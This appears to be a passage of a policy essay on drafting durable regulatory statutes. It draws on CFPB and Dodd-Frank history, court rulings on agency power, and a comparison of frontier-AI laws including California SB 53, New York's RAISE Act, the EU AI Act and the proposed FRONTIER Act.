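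The Treasury cut the office instead. Its first director left at the end of 2017, a year before his term ended, and a Treasury official became acting director. The administration then planned to cut the budget by about a quarter and the staff by about a third, and in 2018 it laid off around 40 people. The assessments on banks cover whatever the office budgets, so the banks paid less and had no reason to complain. Few voters had heard of the office. Its budget recovered under the next administration.

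### One director or a commission

The Obama administration's original plan for the bureau had a board of several members. Congress chose a single director with a five-year term, who could act faster and could not be outvoted. Because the term was longer than a president's, some presidents would have had to keep a director chosen by a predecessor.

In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court held by 5 votes to 4 that Congress could not give so much power to one person whom the president could not dismiss at will. The Court struck down the restriction on dismissal but left the rest of the bureau intact. President Biden was the first to benefit from the ruling when, on his first day in office in 2021, he asked for the resignation of Kathleen Kraninger, a Trump appointee, and she left. Trump dismissed Biden's director, Rohit Chopra, on February 1, 2025.

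Protection from dismissal would not have consistently helped the reform, because it also keeps unsympathetic directors in office. Under the original rule, Kraninger could have stayed until December 2023, through most of Biden's term. If the Senate had promptly confirmed a successor, that person could have served until late 2028 and would probably still be enforcing the law today. Under the original design, policy would have changed more slowly, and the changes would not have coincided with elections.

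After *Seila Law*, many lawyers thought that a commission was the safer design. The Court had upheld limits on the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935. The FTC's statute allowed dismissal only for the reasons that Dodd-Frank later listed for the bureau's director. In March 2025 Trump dismissed both Democratic commissioners anyway, writing that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued, and her case reached the Supreme Court.

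The Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter by 6 votes to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026) explains that the ruling leaves room for protection from presidential removal only at an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power". A regulator that investigates firms and brings cases can hardly meet that description. CBS News' *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling* notes an exception for the Federal Reserve, but a drafter can't count on extending it to a new agency.

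A commission is still useful because several members have to discuss a decision and those in the minority can publish a dissent. But the rules on party balance protect less than they appear to, because they cap the majority party's seats without guaranteeing the minority any. The Block's *Senate panel advances Trump's SEC nominees Johnson and Levine* (2026) explains that the SEC and CFTC are each supposed to have five members, with no more than three from one party. The SEC's last Democrat left in January 2026, and by December only two members remained, both Republicans, according to Coin Insider's *U.S. Senate Banking Committee Advances SEC Nominees Kristin Johnson and Steven Levine*. On December 1 a Senate committee approved one nominee from each party, but neither could take office without a vote of the full Senate.

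A statute could require members of both parties to be present before a commission weakens a rule. If it required this for every decision, a president could stop enforcement by leaving seats empty. The National Labor Relations Board, which needs three members to decide cases, could not do so for most of 2025 after the president dismissed one.

Drafters can also settle who takes over when the top job is vacant. Dodd-Frank makes the CFPB's deputy director serve as acting director when the director is absent or unavailable. When Cordray resigned as director in November 2017, he made an ally, Leandra English, his deputy so that she would succeed him. Trump appointed Mulvaney instead, under the general vacancies law. English sued, and a judge refused to remove Mulvaney because Dodd-Frank did not clearly override that law. More explicit wording could have given her a much better case, though since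 *Seila Law* a president could dismiss a deputy he disliked.

Under the same vacancies law, Vought ran the bureau for almost eighteen months without Senate confirmation. The law limits how long acting officials may serve, but a pending nomination extends that period, so Vought stayed in place when the president nominated another official in November 2025. His time ran out on August 1, 2026, and his deputy, Mark Paoletta, took over, according to Mondaq's *Paoletta Becomes CFPB Acting Director*. For a new agency, a drafter could set a shorter limit that nominations do not extend. The statute could also bar an acting head from dismissing large numbers of staff or withdrawing final rules, although after *Slaughter* the executive would probably challenge that restriction.

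Specific statutory duties now offer more protection than the leader's job security. Jackson could order the bureau to keep working because Congress had required it to run a complaint system, maintain certain offices and publish certain reports. She had much less to enforce where the statute allowed the bureau to act without requiring it to.

### The case against insulation

Critics say insulated agencies escape democratic control. The bureau can write any rules "necessary or appropriate" to carry out the consumer finance laws, and under its original design the president could not readily dismiss its director. Congress could not use the yearly budget to object, and voters who disliked the bureau's policy could not vote out anyone able to change it quickly. Chief Justice John Roberts made the president's side of this argument in *Slaughter*, writing that such officials "exercise the president's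 power, not their own", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies* (2026). Vought made the case to Congress in July 2026, urging a House panel to limit the bureau's funding and authority, according to Law360's *'Bind Our Agency': Vought Urges House To Curb CFPB Powers*.

Defenders of this arrangement usually reply that an elected Congress chose it and can change it. Congress did so in 2025, when it cut the bureau's maximum funding nearly in half in a bill that passed the Senate by one vote. The bureau also had more supervision than its critics suggest. Congress's audit office checks its accounts every year, and the oversight council can set aside a rule that endangers the financial system. No other executive body had that power over an agency's rules. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in her dissent in *Slaughter* that history and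 long practice let Congress limit the president's reasons for dismissing commissioners.

Yearly appropriations also pose a democratic problem, because they let one chamber, or a few members of a committee, withhold money from a law that they lack the votes to repeal. Vought's refusal to request money had a similar effect, since the consumer laws remained in force while the executive tried to weaken the agency that enforced them. His supporters can fairly answer that voters had just elected a president who wanted a smaller government. But that president's party also controlled Congress and could have tried to repeal the laws openly.

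The objection is strongest when an agency decides important policy itself, and weaker when the agency applies duties that Congress has already spelled out. For an agency with broad powers, a five-year budget cycle could be a reasonable compromise. If Congress could not agree on a new budget, the existing amount would continue, adjusted for inflation. Elected members would regularly have to review the agency's work, and its opponents would need a majority to cut its funding.

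## Preparing for courts, later Congresses and absent enforcers

Even if an agency has enough money and a willing director, a court may strike down its rules or a newly elected Congress may cancel them. A rule that survives does little if the agency later stops enforcing it.

### Who decides what an unclear statute means

Under *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision, a judge who found a statute unclear had to accept the agency's reading if it was reasonable, even if the judge would have read the text differently. The Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now find the best reading themselves and can treat the agency's view only as informed advice. That advice may be especially useful if the agency adopted its view soon after enactment and has kept to it since.

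Congress can still give an agency discretion. *After Chevron* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) points out that *Chevron* never governed the powers that Congress expressly delegates, and that such delegations remain lawful if the statute gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Among its examples of wording that works, the Supreme Court cited a labor law that exempts some home companions and leaves the key terms to be "defined and delimited by regulations of the Secretary". Words such as "appropriate" and "reasonable" can also leave an agency some flexibility.

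The table applies this to bankers' incentive pay, which Dodd-Frank told regulators to restrain without defining "excessive". All the wording is invented.

| Statutory wording | Who decides what is excessive |
|---|---|
| "No bank shall give excessive incentive pay." | A judge |
| The same ban, plus "The agency may write rules to carry out this section." | Probably still a judge, though the agency can fill in other details |
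| "No bank shall give excessive incentive pay, as the agency defines that term by rule." | The agency, within boundaries that a judge sets |
| "No bank shall give incentive pay that the agency finds excessive, considering the bank's size and risks." | The agency, if it considers both factors and explains itself |
| "In defining excessive pay, the agency shall not count deferred pay." | The agency in general, but a judge decides what "deferred" means |

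Even the third and fourth versions leave the agency open to challenge. One law let the EPA regulate power plants if it found this "appropriate and necessary". In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled against the EPA because it had refused to consider cost when making that finding.

Dodd-Frank also shows a weaker way to protect an agency's interpretations. Section 1022 requires courts to give the consumer bureau's interpretations the deference they would give if it were the only agency administering the consumer laws. This was valuable in 2010, but the section sets no level of deference of its own, so it lost most of its value when the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*. A clause giving the bureau power to define particular terms would have been safer.

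### The debit-card fee cap

Congress gave the Federal Reserve discretion over debit-card fees with the words "reasonable and proportional", then restricted that discretion. The text quoted in Mondaq's *ND District Court Invalidates Longstanding Debit Card Interchange Rule* required the Fed to count a bank's "incremental cost" of authorizing, clearing or settling a particular transaction, and to ignore costs "not specific to a particular electronic debit transaction".

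Some costs arguably fit neither description. A fraud loss, for example, comes from a particular purchase but isn't a cost of authorizing, clearing or settling it. The Fed thought it had discretion over these costs, and its 2011 cap of 21 cents plus 0.05 percent of the purchase allowed for several of them.

Merchants sued four months after the Fed published the rule. A trial judge agreed with them, but in 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the rule as resting generally on "reasonable constructions of the statute". On October 26, 2026, the Eighth Circuit, the appeals court for North Dakota and six other states, looked for the best reading instead and unanimously ruled against the Fed. It took "incremental cost" to mean the added cost of processing one more transaction, according to National Law Review's *Eighth Circuit Invalidates Federal Reserve's 21-Cent Debit Card Interchange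 Fee Cap*. Under that reading, a bank can count the cost of fraud detection if it pays a contractor for each transaction, but not if it buys software for a flat fee. The court accepted this odd result because it thought the text required it. The Fed couldn't rely on its general power to write rules, because Congress had limited which costs the Fed could consider.

A federal judge in Kentucky upheld the same rule in 2025, also without *Chevron*, so *Loper Bright* alone does not explain all of this. He held that the Fed could decide how to treat the middle group of costs, as the Cato Institute's *It's Time to Get Rid of Debit Fee Price Controls* explains. Pizzolato (2026) reported in *Debit fee battle 'huge looming threat' to large retail banks* that the Sixth Circuit was due to hear that case in October. If the Sixth Circuit sides with the Kentucky judge, the two appeals courts will disagree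 and the Supreme Court may have to step in.

Senator Dick Durbin, who wrote the provision, has taken the merchants' side. His office's *Durbin Files Amicus Brief In Support Of The U.S. District Court* (2026) records his view that the Fed included costs his amendment did not allow. This is weak evidence of what Congress agreed to in 2010, because other members may have understood the text differently when they voted for it. Card issuers reply that they have relied on the rule for years, according to ABA Banking Journal (2026). America's Credit Unions' *Fed interchange rule challenge heard by appeals court* adds that the merchants' reading would force caps far below issuers' actual costs.

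The Fed lost mainly on the detailed part of the provision. Congress carefully described two groups of costs but did not say how to treat costs that fell into neither. It could have settled the matter with one more sentence: "The Board shall decide by rule whether to count any other cost." The Cato Institute, which opposes the cap, instead argues that *Chevron* encouraged Congress to pass bad laws and leave agencies to make them work.

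The old cap remains in force for now. The parties had 45 days to ask for a rehearing, and the court's formal order usually follows a week after that deadline, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Court strikes down debit-card swipe-fee cap, opening door to lower merchant costs*. The Fed must then write a new rule. National Law Review's *Eighth Circuit Vacates Federal Reserve's Debit-Card Interchange Fee Cap* notes that the Fed may use a proxy such as average variable cost instead of measuring every transaction.

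On a $100 purchase, the current formula lets a bank collect 27 cents, including a penny for fraud prevention. The Fed has proposed but never adopted a lower cap, which would allow 19.7 cents, and the Eighth Circuit's reading could reduce that further. Shoppers may not benefit from a lower cap, since only about 1 percent of merchants lowered their prices after the original cap took effect, according to the Cato Institute.

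### Old rules and new plaintiffs

The plaintiff in the North Dakota case, a truck stop called Corner Post, opened in 2018, seven years after the Fed wrote the rule. Most suits against the federal government must start within six years. The lower courts counted from the rule's publication, so by their count the deadline had passed before Corner Post opened. The Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Corner Post, Inc. v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2024) that the six years begin when the rule first injures the particular plaintiff. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson warned in dissent that opponents could now sue agencies "in perpetuity".

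An industry that has missed the deadline may therefore need only a new member in order to sue. Trade associations had filed this suit, and Corner Post joined them later. The majority thought earlier decisions would often settle late challenges, and *Loper Bright* likewise left *Chevron*-era rulings standing. But an appeals court's ruling binds only the courts below it, so the 2014 decision in Washington did not bind judges in North Dakota.

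Congress can write a time limit for legal challenges into a statute. Some challenges under the Clean Water Act must begin within 120 days of the agency's action, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Corner Post and the Statute of Limitations for Administrative Procedure Act Claims* (2024). Two bills introduced in July 2024 would have started the six-year period at the agency's final action for most rules, but neither became law.

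A drafter who wants finality should also name one court to hear challenges and address firms that wait to challenge a rule until the agency prosecutes them. In 2025 the Supreme Court held that defendants in enforcement cases can generally dispute an agency's reading of a statute unless Congress has clearly ruled that out. A clause might read: "A person may challenge a rule under this section only in the D.C. Circuit and within 120 days of its publication, and may not challenge it in an enforcement case."

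A short time limit on challenges to a rule would expire before a firm founded in the rule's second year could sue. The statute could let that firm ask the agency to change the rule and sue over a refusal. A short limit also protects weak rules, not just strong ones. Corner Post wanted a stricter cap than the Fed had set, and a 120-day limit would have kept it out of court.

### The Congressional Review Act in practice

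An agency must send each new rule to Congress. Members then have about 60 days, not counting long recesses, to introduce a resolution canceling it, and senators can't filibuster the resolution during a period of 60 session days. If Congress adjourns for the year before that period ends, the count starts again early in the next session. The next Congress and president can therefore cancel rules finished after some point in the summer of an election year.

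Congress canceled only one rule in the law's first twenty years. It had canceled twenty by the end of 2024, and it canceled more than a dozen others in the first half of 2025.

A resolution must cancel the whole rule, including parts that nobody opposed. The ban on reissuing it in "substantially the same form" ends only if a later law specifically authorizes a new rule. The Act bars judicial review of decisions made under it, and courts have done little to define that phrase. Nobody knows how different a new rule must be, so cautious agencies avoid anything close to the canceled text.

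On May 9, 2025, President Trump signed two resolutions canceling consumer-bureau rules from the last weeks of 2024. One rule would have pushed large banks to cap most overdraft fees at $5 or at their costs. The other would have put the biggest payment apps under regular examination by the bureau. The bureau wrote both rules under its general powers. Because Congress had not ordered either one, the bureau has no duty to replace them, and a future director who wants to act on overdrafts must guess what the ban on similar rules still allows.

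### Section 1504: one order and three rules

Oil and mining companies often pay governments large sums for the right to drill or dig, and corrupt officials can steal the money if citizens don't know how much arrived. Section 1504 of Dodd-Frank gave the SEC 270 days to write a rule requiring companies that file annual reports with it to disclose these payments for each project and each government.

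The SEC adopted its first rule in August 2012, more than a year late and after the charity Oxfam had sued over the delay. The rule required each company to publish its own report. An industry group sued, and in July 2013 a federal judge struck the rule down. He held that the SEC had misread the statute as requiring companies' reports to be public. Congress had told companies to report to the SEC and the SEC to publish a "compilation" of the information where practicable, which could be less than the full reports. He also faulted the SEC for refusing any exemption for countries that forbid disclosure. Four weeks later, the SEC published a list that still had section 1504 under "Final Rules", with a note that a court had vacated the rule.

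Oxfam sued again, and a court put the SEC on a schedule. The SEC issued its second rule on June 27, 2016, again requiring public reports but with a fuller explanation. The cutoff for protecting rules from cancellation by the next Congress turned out to be June 13, two weeks earlier. Congress canceled the rule in February 2017.

The resolution left section 1504 in force, so the SEC still had to write a rule. When Congress cancels a rule that has a statutory deadline, the Congressional Review Act gives the agency one more year. The SEC missed that deadline too and adopted its third rule in December 2020, by 3 votes to 2. To avoid the Act's ban on similar rules, it let companies combine many contracts into one "project" and exempted them where foreign law or an existing contract forbids disclosure. Most companies filed their first reports in 2024, fourteen years after Congress ordered them.

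So the order outlasted two rules and eventually produced disclosure. The overdraft rule had no such order behind it. Congress also left important details out of section 1504. If the text had defined "project" as a single contract and required each company to publish its report, the plaintiffs in the first lawsuit would have lost their main argument. The ban on similar rules could not have forced the SEC to drop those requirements, because they would have been in the statute.

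Setting a deadline in the first two years of a presidential term also offers some protection, because an agency can run late and still finish before the term's last summer, when new rules become easier for the next Congress to overturn. Congress could also exempt a law's rules from the Congressional Review Act, as it did for monetary policy when it passed the Act. A later Congress could then undo them only through an ordinary law, which a Senate minority can filibuster. Such an exemption would be hard to get into a bill. There is also a fair argument against it, since an outgoing administration can finish a controversial rule after losing an election, and the voters who just chose its opponents have some claim to be heard.

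### State enforcement when the bureau withdrew

In 2004 the OCC declared that many state lending laws did not apply to national banks, and it did little itself about the risky mortgages that some of those laws addressed. Congress tried to prevent a repetition in Dodd-Frank. The Act's consumer title lets states protect consumers more strongly than federal law does. Section 1042 also lets state attorneys general enforce federal duties, including the Act's ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. They must normally notify the consumer bureau before suing, but they don't need its permission.

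A state attorney general can enforce the bureau's rules against national banks, but not the ban in the Act itself. If the bureau writes no rule, or withdraws one, the state cannot bring that claim against many of the country's largest banks. It must then rely on its own law, and the bank may argue that federal law overrides it.

In 2025 the bureau dropped more than twenty pending enforcement cases. In an internal memo that April, it told staff to leave more work to the states and avoid duplicating it. New York took up some of the abandoned cases. In May its attorney general sued Capital One over savings accounts, after the bureau had dropped a suit in which it claimed that customers lost more than $2 billion in interest. In August she sued the company that runs the payment network Zelle over fraud, but not the three large banks that the bureau had sued along with it.

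New York also widened its consumer law in December 2025, letting the attorney general act against unfair and abusive practices as well as deceptive ones. California had prepared earlier with a 2020 law that gave its financial regulator powers modeled on the bureau's.

These are two rich states with large legal staffs. Section 1042 does much less for borrowers in a state with a small consumer office or an attorney general who agrees with the bureau's withdrawal. States also can't easily replace the bureau's examiners, who find problems inside a company before customers complain. Twenty-two states went to court to keep the bureau funded, which suggests that they see these limits.

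### Private lawsuits and whistleblower awards

A statute can also enlist people outside government.

| Enforcer | Can act if the federal agency won't? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| State attorney general | Yes | Uneven staff and politics |
| Injured customer or investor | Yes | Arbitration clauses, small individual losses |
| Whistleblower paid from penalties | No | The agency must bring a case |
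| Whistleblower suing for the government | Usually | Covers only claims the statute assigns to the government |

Older laws on loan disclosures and credit reports let consumers sue, but Dodd-Frank's general ban on abusive practices does not. Even where consumers can sue, a company can often avoid class actions by putting an arbitration clause in its contracts. The bureau wrote a rule against that practice in 2017, but Congress canceled it within months, with the vice president breaking a tie in the Senate. Plaintiffs in federal court must also show real harm. A credit reporting company had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or criminals, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that only 1,853 of them could recover damages for the error, because the company had not sent the others' files to any lender.

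Private suits can also settle too cheaply. Capital One's customers brought their own class action over the same savings accounts, and their lawyers agreed to settle for $425 million. New York and other states objected that the settlement gave customers too little, and in November 2025 the judge refused to approve it. Here the public enforcers improved on the private suit, but they had an offer to challenge only because customers had sued.

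Whistleblower awards have been one of Dodd-Frank's clearer successes. Someone whose information leads to SEC penalties above $1 million receives 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. By late 2024 the SEC had awarded more than $2 billion. The payments come from a fund financed by penalties, so Congress doesn't vote on them each year. But an award depends on the SEC bringing a case, so even someone with an excellent tip receives nothing if the agency stops enforcing.

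The False Claims Act, a Civil War law against fraud on the government, avoids this problem by letting a whistleblower sue on the government's behalf even if the Justice Department declines the case. Drafters shouldn't make such suits the only backup, because the department can still ask a court to dismiss them, and a Florida judge held in 2024 that they unconstitutionally give executive power to a private person. Drafters should also protect employees who report problems to their own managers, because the Supreme Court held in 2018 that Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation covers only those who have gone to the SEC.

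### The case for one national rule

Businesses that operate nationally have good reasons to want a single rule. Following fifty different rules costs money, which is hardest on small firms that can't afford lawyers for each state. Two states may impose duties that no single product can satisfy. If a firm can't vary its product by state, the strictest large state in effect sets the rule for everyone, including people who had no vote there.

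A current example is an Illinois law that, from July 2027, will restrict the fees banks collect on the tax and tip portions of card purchases (Sheppard, *Retail Groups Challenge OCC and NCUA Actions on Illinois Interchange Law*, 2026). Card systems ordinarily process a single total, so separating these amounts for Illinois could mean changing software and terminals far outside the state.

Federal regulators have moved to block the Illinois law. The OCC issued a rule in April 2026 declaring that federal law overrides the state law for national banks, and the regulator of credit unions followed in June. In November nine merchant associations sued both agencies, according to National Law Review's *Merchants File Separate Lawsuits Challenging OCC and NCUA Actions*. They complain that the agencies acted without notice and comment, and that the OCC skipped procedures required for preemption decisions.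 Dodd-Frank added those procedures after the 2004 episode and required judges to weigh the OCC's preemption decisions by their thoroughness and reasoning, which is close to what *Loper Bright* now requires for every agency.

A national rule can displace state protection even if the federal protection meant to replace it never arrives, as may happen with medical debt. In July 2025 a Texas judge struck down the bureau's rule removing most medical bills from credit reports, at the joint request of the bureau and the industry groups that had sued it. That October the bureau declared that federal law overrides state laws on what credit reports may contain, including those on medical debt. If courts accept that view, neither level of government will restrict the reporting of such debt.

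Congress can get much of the uniformity without this risk by writing one federal duty and letting the states enforce it. Companies would follow a single text, although judges in different states could still read it differently until an appeal settled the point. Congress could reduce that problem by requiring states to notify the agency before suing and letting the agency join the case.

Congress could also preempt state law only while a federal rule is in force: "State law on this subject does not apply to a firm while a final rule under this section binds that firm." If a court struck the rule down or the agency repealed it, state law would apply again. Industry would then have a reason to defend the federal rule, much as it does under a fallback provision. A hostile agency could issue an empty rule to displace state law, so only a rule that meets minimum requirements in the statute should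 have that effect.

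## How current AI laws and bills divide statute from rule

California, New York and Illinois have laws regulating frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the European Union covers the same models in its AI Act. Legislators usually define these models by the computing power used to train them. Congress has not passed such a law. Its main proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House on July 23, 2026. The table compares four of these texts.

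| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act, general-purpose models | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models trained with over 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same | All such models; extra duties presumed above 10^25 operations | Over 10^26 operations, with two higher tiers set by revenue and spending |
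| Binds without a rule | Safety framework, reports on new models, incident reports in 15 days | Similar, with incident reports in 72 hours | Documentation; risk assessment and incident reports for the largest models | Safety framework, yearly audit, reports on new models |
| Left to others | Little | Further rules by a new state office | Code of practice, later technical standards | Minimum content of frameworks, licensing of verifiers, reporting channel |
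| Dates | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025; fines a year later | Three rules due in 180 days, framework in a year |
| If the detail is late | Main duties apply | Main duties apply | Duties apply; the Commission may write common rules | Some duties apply, others never start |
| Who may move thresholds | Legislature | Legislature | European Commission | Under Secretary, upward only |
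| Funding | State budget | Charges on large developers | EU budget | Fees for registration only |
| Main enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission | US attorney general, and state ones who opt in |
| Sunset | None | None | None | None |

California's law took effect with hardly any rulemaking. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, and must follow it. The company writes the detail that an agency would otherwise have to supply, so the duty can apply before any agency issues rules. But the legislature did not decide how safe a model has to be. A developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company earning more than $500 million a year.

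Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and it now follows California's law closely. Its main addition is an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that large developers pay for. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists Illinois's SB 315 as a closely related law.

### Europe's two timetables

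The EU AI Act is a rough test of what happens when the technical detail for a duty arrives late. Companies that offer general-purpose models had to meet their duties from August 2, 2025. The Act called for a code of practice by May 2 to give them a recognized way to comply, but the code did not come out until July 10. The duties still began on time because they were in the Act itself and companies could show compliance by other means. It also helped that the Commission could not fine anyone for another year.

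The Act's text also set duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, which were due to begin in August 2026. Firms had expected to prove compliance through technical standards, but the European standards bodies were well behind schedule in writing them. An amending law postponed the duties to December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2, 2028. It entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the first duties would have applied, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

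The high-risk duties would legally have applied even without the standards, and firms would have had to comply with the Act's general wording and risk misreading it. The general wording thus served as a fallback, but legislators suspended it before it could apply. The Commission first proposed starting the duties a set time after it declared the standards ready, with the two new dates as the latest possible start dates. The final law has only the fixed dates, so further delays to the standards cannot postpone the duties without another amendment.

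The two groups of duties also differ in whom they cover. Fairly few companies build general-purpose models, and most of them have large legal staffs. The high-risk duties reach employers, banks and hospitals across the continent, so delaying them was much more popular.

Colorado had similar trouble with its 2024 law on high-risk AI. The state replaced it in May 2026, before any court had ruled on suits by Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

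### The FRONTIER Act if the rules are late

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would make most of the rules. It sorts companies into three tiers. A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer has also earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. For a very large frontier developer, those thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. Because the test counts spending and sets a low revenue threshold, it covers well-funded laboratories that sell little and would escape most of California's duties.

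The Under Secretary would have 180 days to finish three sets of rules by notice and comment. One would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Another would govern licensing of "independent verification organizations", private bodies that would assess very large developers. The third would define which changes to a model or framework are big enough to require new disclosures. The bill has no fallback if any of them is late, so the effect of a delay would depend on the wording of each duty.

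| Provision | Starts | Depends on | If the Under Secretary does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public report on each new model | Enactment | Nothing | Binds |
| Published framework and yearly compliance audit | One year after enactment | Nothing | Binds, but the company chooses most of the content |
| Report to police within 24 hours if an incident threatens lives | Enactment | Nothing | Binds |
| Incident report to Commerce within 72 hours | When the channel opens | A reporting channel, due in 180 days | There is no channel to report through |
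| Summaries of risks from internal use, every three months | When the channel opens | The same channel | The same |
| Independent verification | One year after the first license | Licensing rules and a licensed verifier | Never starts |
| Suits by state attorneys general | After they opt in | Procedures that the Under Secretary "may" write | Open to dispute |
| Ban on state rules | Enactment | Nothing | Applies |

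The framework duty is the best protected. Section 4 lists topics that a framework must cover, such as how the company identifies dangerous capabilities and protects its models from theft. But it mostly requires information about how the company handles each topic, and leaves the minimum requirements to the rule. Trahan's office describes the frameworks as conforming to that rule, but Section 4 doesn't mention the rule, and its penalties apply to violations of "this section". A court would probably read the two provisions together, but Congress could remove the doubt with a short cross-reference.

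Incident reporting is more vulnerable to agency delay. A developer must report through "the mechanism established" by the Under Secretary, so a company could argue that it has no duty until the mechanism exists. California's law avoids this problem by requiring companies to report to a named state office.

Verification is the part that depends most on the agency. A very large developer has to hire a verifier within a year after the Under Secretary "first licenses" one that has capacity. Dodd-Frank's section 716 had the same weakness, since it covered only dealers that had registered under rules not yet written. Before licensing a verifier, the Under Secretary must also find every element of its plan adequate, which gives a reluctant official an easy reason to refuse.

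Suppose the president signed the bill on July 1, 2027. The licensing rules would be due at the end of December. If the first license took another six months, very large developers would have until about the end of June 2029 to hire a verifier, and the first report could come six months after that. A new president takes office in January 2029, so the next administration could rewrite the rules before any verifier had finished its first report. If the rules were eight months late, the next Congress could probably also cancel them under the Congressional Review Act.

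Once verification starts, section 5 requires the developer to describe what it has done or intends to do about the verifier's findings, and the verifier to give an opinion on whether that is enough. It does not directly require the developer to fix what the verifier finds. The bill leaves "circumstances mandating corrective action" to the licensing rules. Those rules therefore determine whether the reports are binding or only advisory, and they are the rules that very large developers would have most reason to delay.

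The bill's closest thing to a fallback seems accidental. From one year after enactment, a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee, and the Under Secretary sets the form and the fee. If the Under Secretary set neither, nobody could comply, and the text, read literally, would ban large developers from developing or operating frontier models. Courts are unlikely to enforce it that way. The penalty in that subsection is only $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which would worry few companies that spend billions on AI.

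### Thresholds, emergency orders and money

The Under Secretary may raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. The bill also tells the Under Secretary to set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk. These instructions conflict if cheaper training makes smaller models dangerous. A later Under Secretary who thought a predecessor had exempted too many companies might not be able to reverse the change, because repealing an increase looks a lot like a decrease. (The power also refers to "subsection (l) of section 2", although section 2 has only numbered paragraphs. That is probably left over from an earlier draft, and Congress could easily correct it.)

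The Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders without first making a rule. These orders could suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of a model if the Secretary found an "imminent catastrophic risk". Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute, in one of several listed ways, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The Secretary would start with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding.

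The company has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide. If both use all their time, the decision comes on day 40, leaving the Secretary five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. If the hearing runs a week over, the restriction ends, and the Secretary can't issue another provisional order on the same facts. These limits protect companies from open-ended orders, which is reasonable when an order can shut down a company's main product, but they also mean that every restriction ends unless the Secretary keeps acting.

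Section 8 would be the federal government's only means of restricting a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so not even the president could step in if the Secretary didn't act. A verifier that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary would only have to consider issuing an order.

The Secretary also appoints the Under Secretary. This avoids a long wait for Senate confirmation, but one cabinet member could leave the office empty or fill it with an opponent of the law. The bill doesn't specify who would write the rules if the post were vacant. As the consumer bureau's history shows, protection from dismissal would no longer solve that problem.

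The bill authorizes no money beyond fees that cover the cost of registration, although the Under Secretary would have to write the rules, run a confidential reporting system, review every developer's reports and supervise the verifiers. The Commerce Department would have to pay for this work from its ordinary budget, which Congress votes on every year.

### Displacing state law before the federal rules exist

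Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. It has no start date, so it would apply on enactment, and no end date. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors and regulate how people use AI.

California could argue that duties already in force are not "new", but Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. If a court agreed with Trahan's office, those laws would be preempted a year before the federal framework duty began, and perhaps two years or more before the first verification report. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute otherwise welcomed the bill, but in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases it asked Congress not to preempt state laws "until their federal replacements are ready".

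The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws without a statute. A December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement that would treat some of them as preempted. The administration also lobbied in the states. Utah's HB 286 would have required developers above the same 10^26 threshold to publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported that the bill died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable". Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to try again, but section 9 would bar most of what he proposed.

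Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, made the familiar argument that differing state laws are hardest on smaller companies (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That argument is weaker for this bill because its heavier duties fall only on developers that have spent at least $1 billion.

### The June draft and the November revision

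The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026. The draft relied on an existing Commerce Department office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, it authorized $100 million a year for the center from 2027 to 2029 and let the center charge fees to verifiers and large developers. Congress would still have had to appropriate the $300 million, because an authorization only permits spending. But the fees would have given the center a source of income that the July bill does not provide to the Under Secretary.

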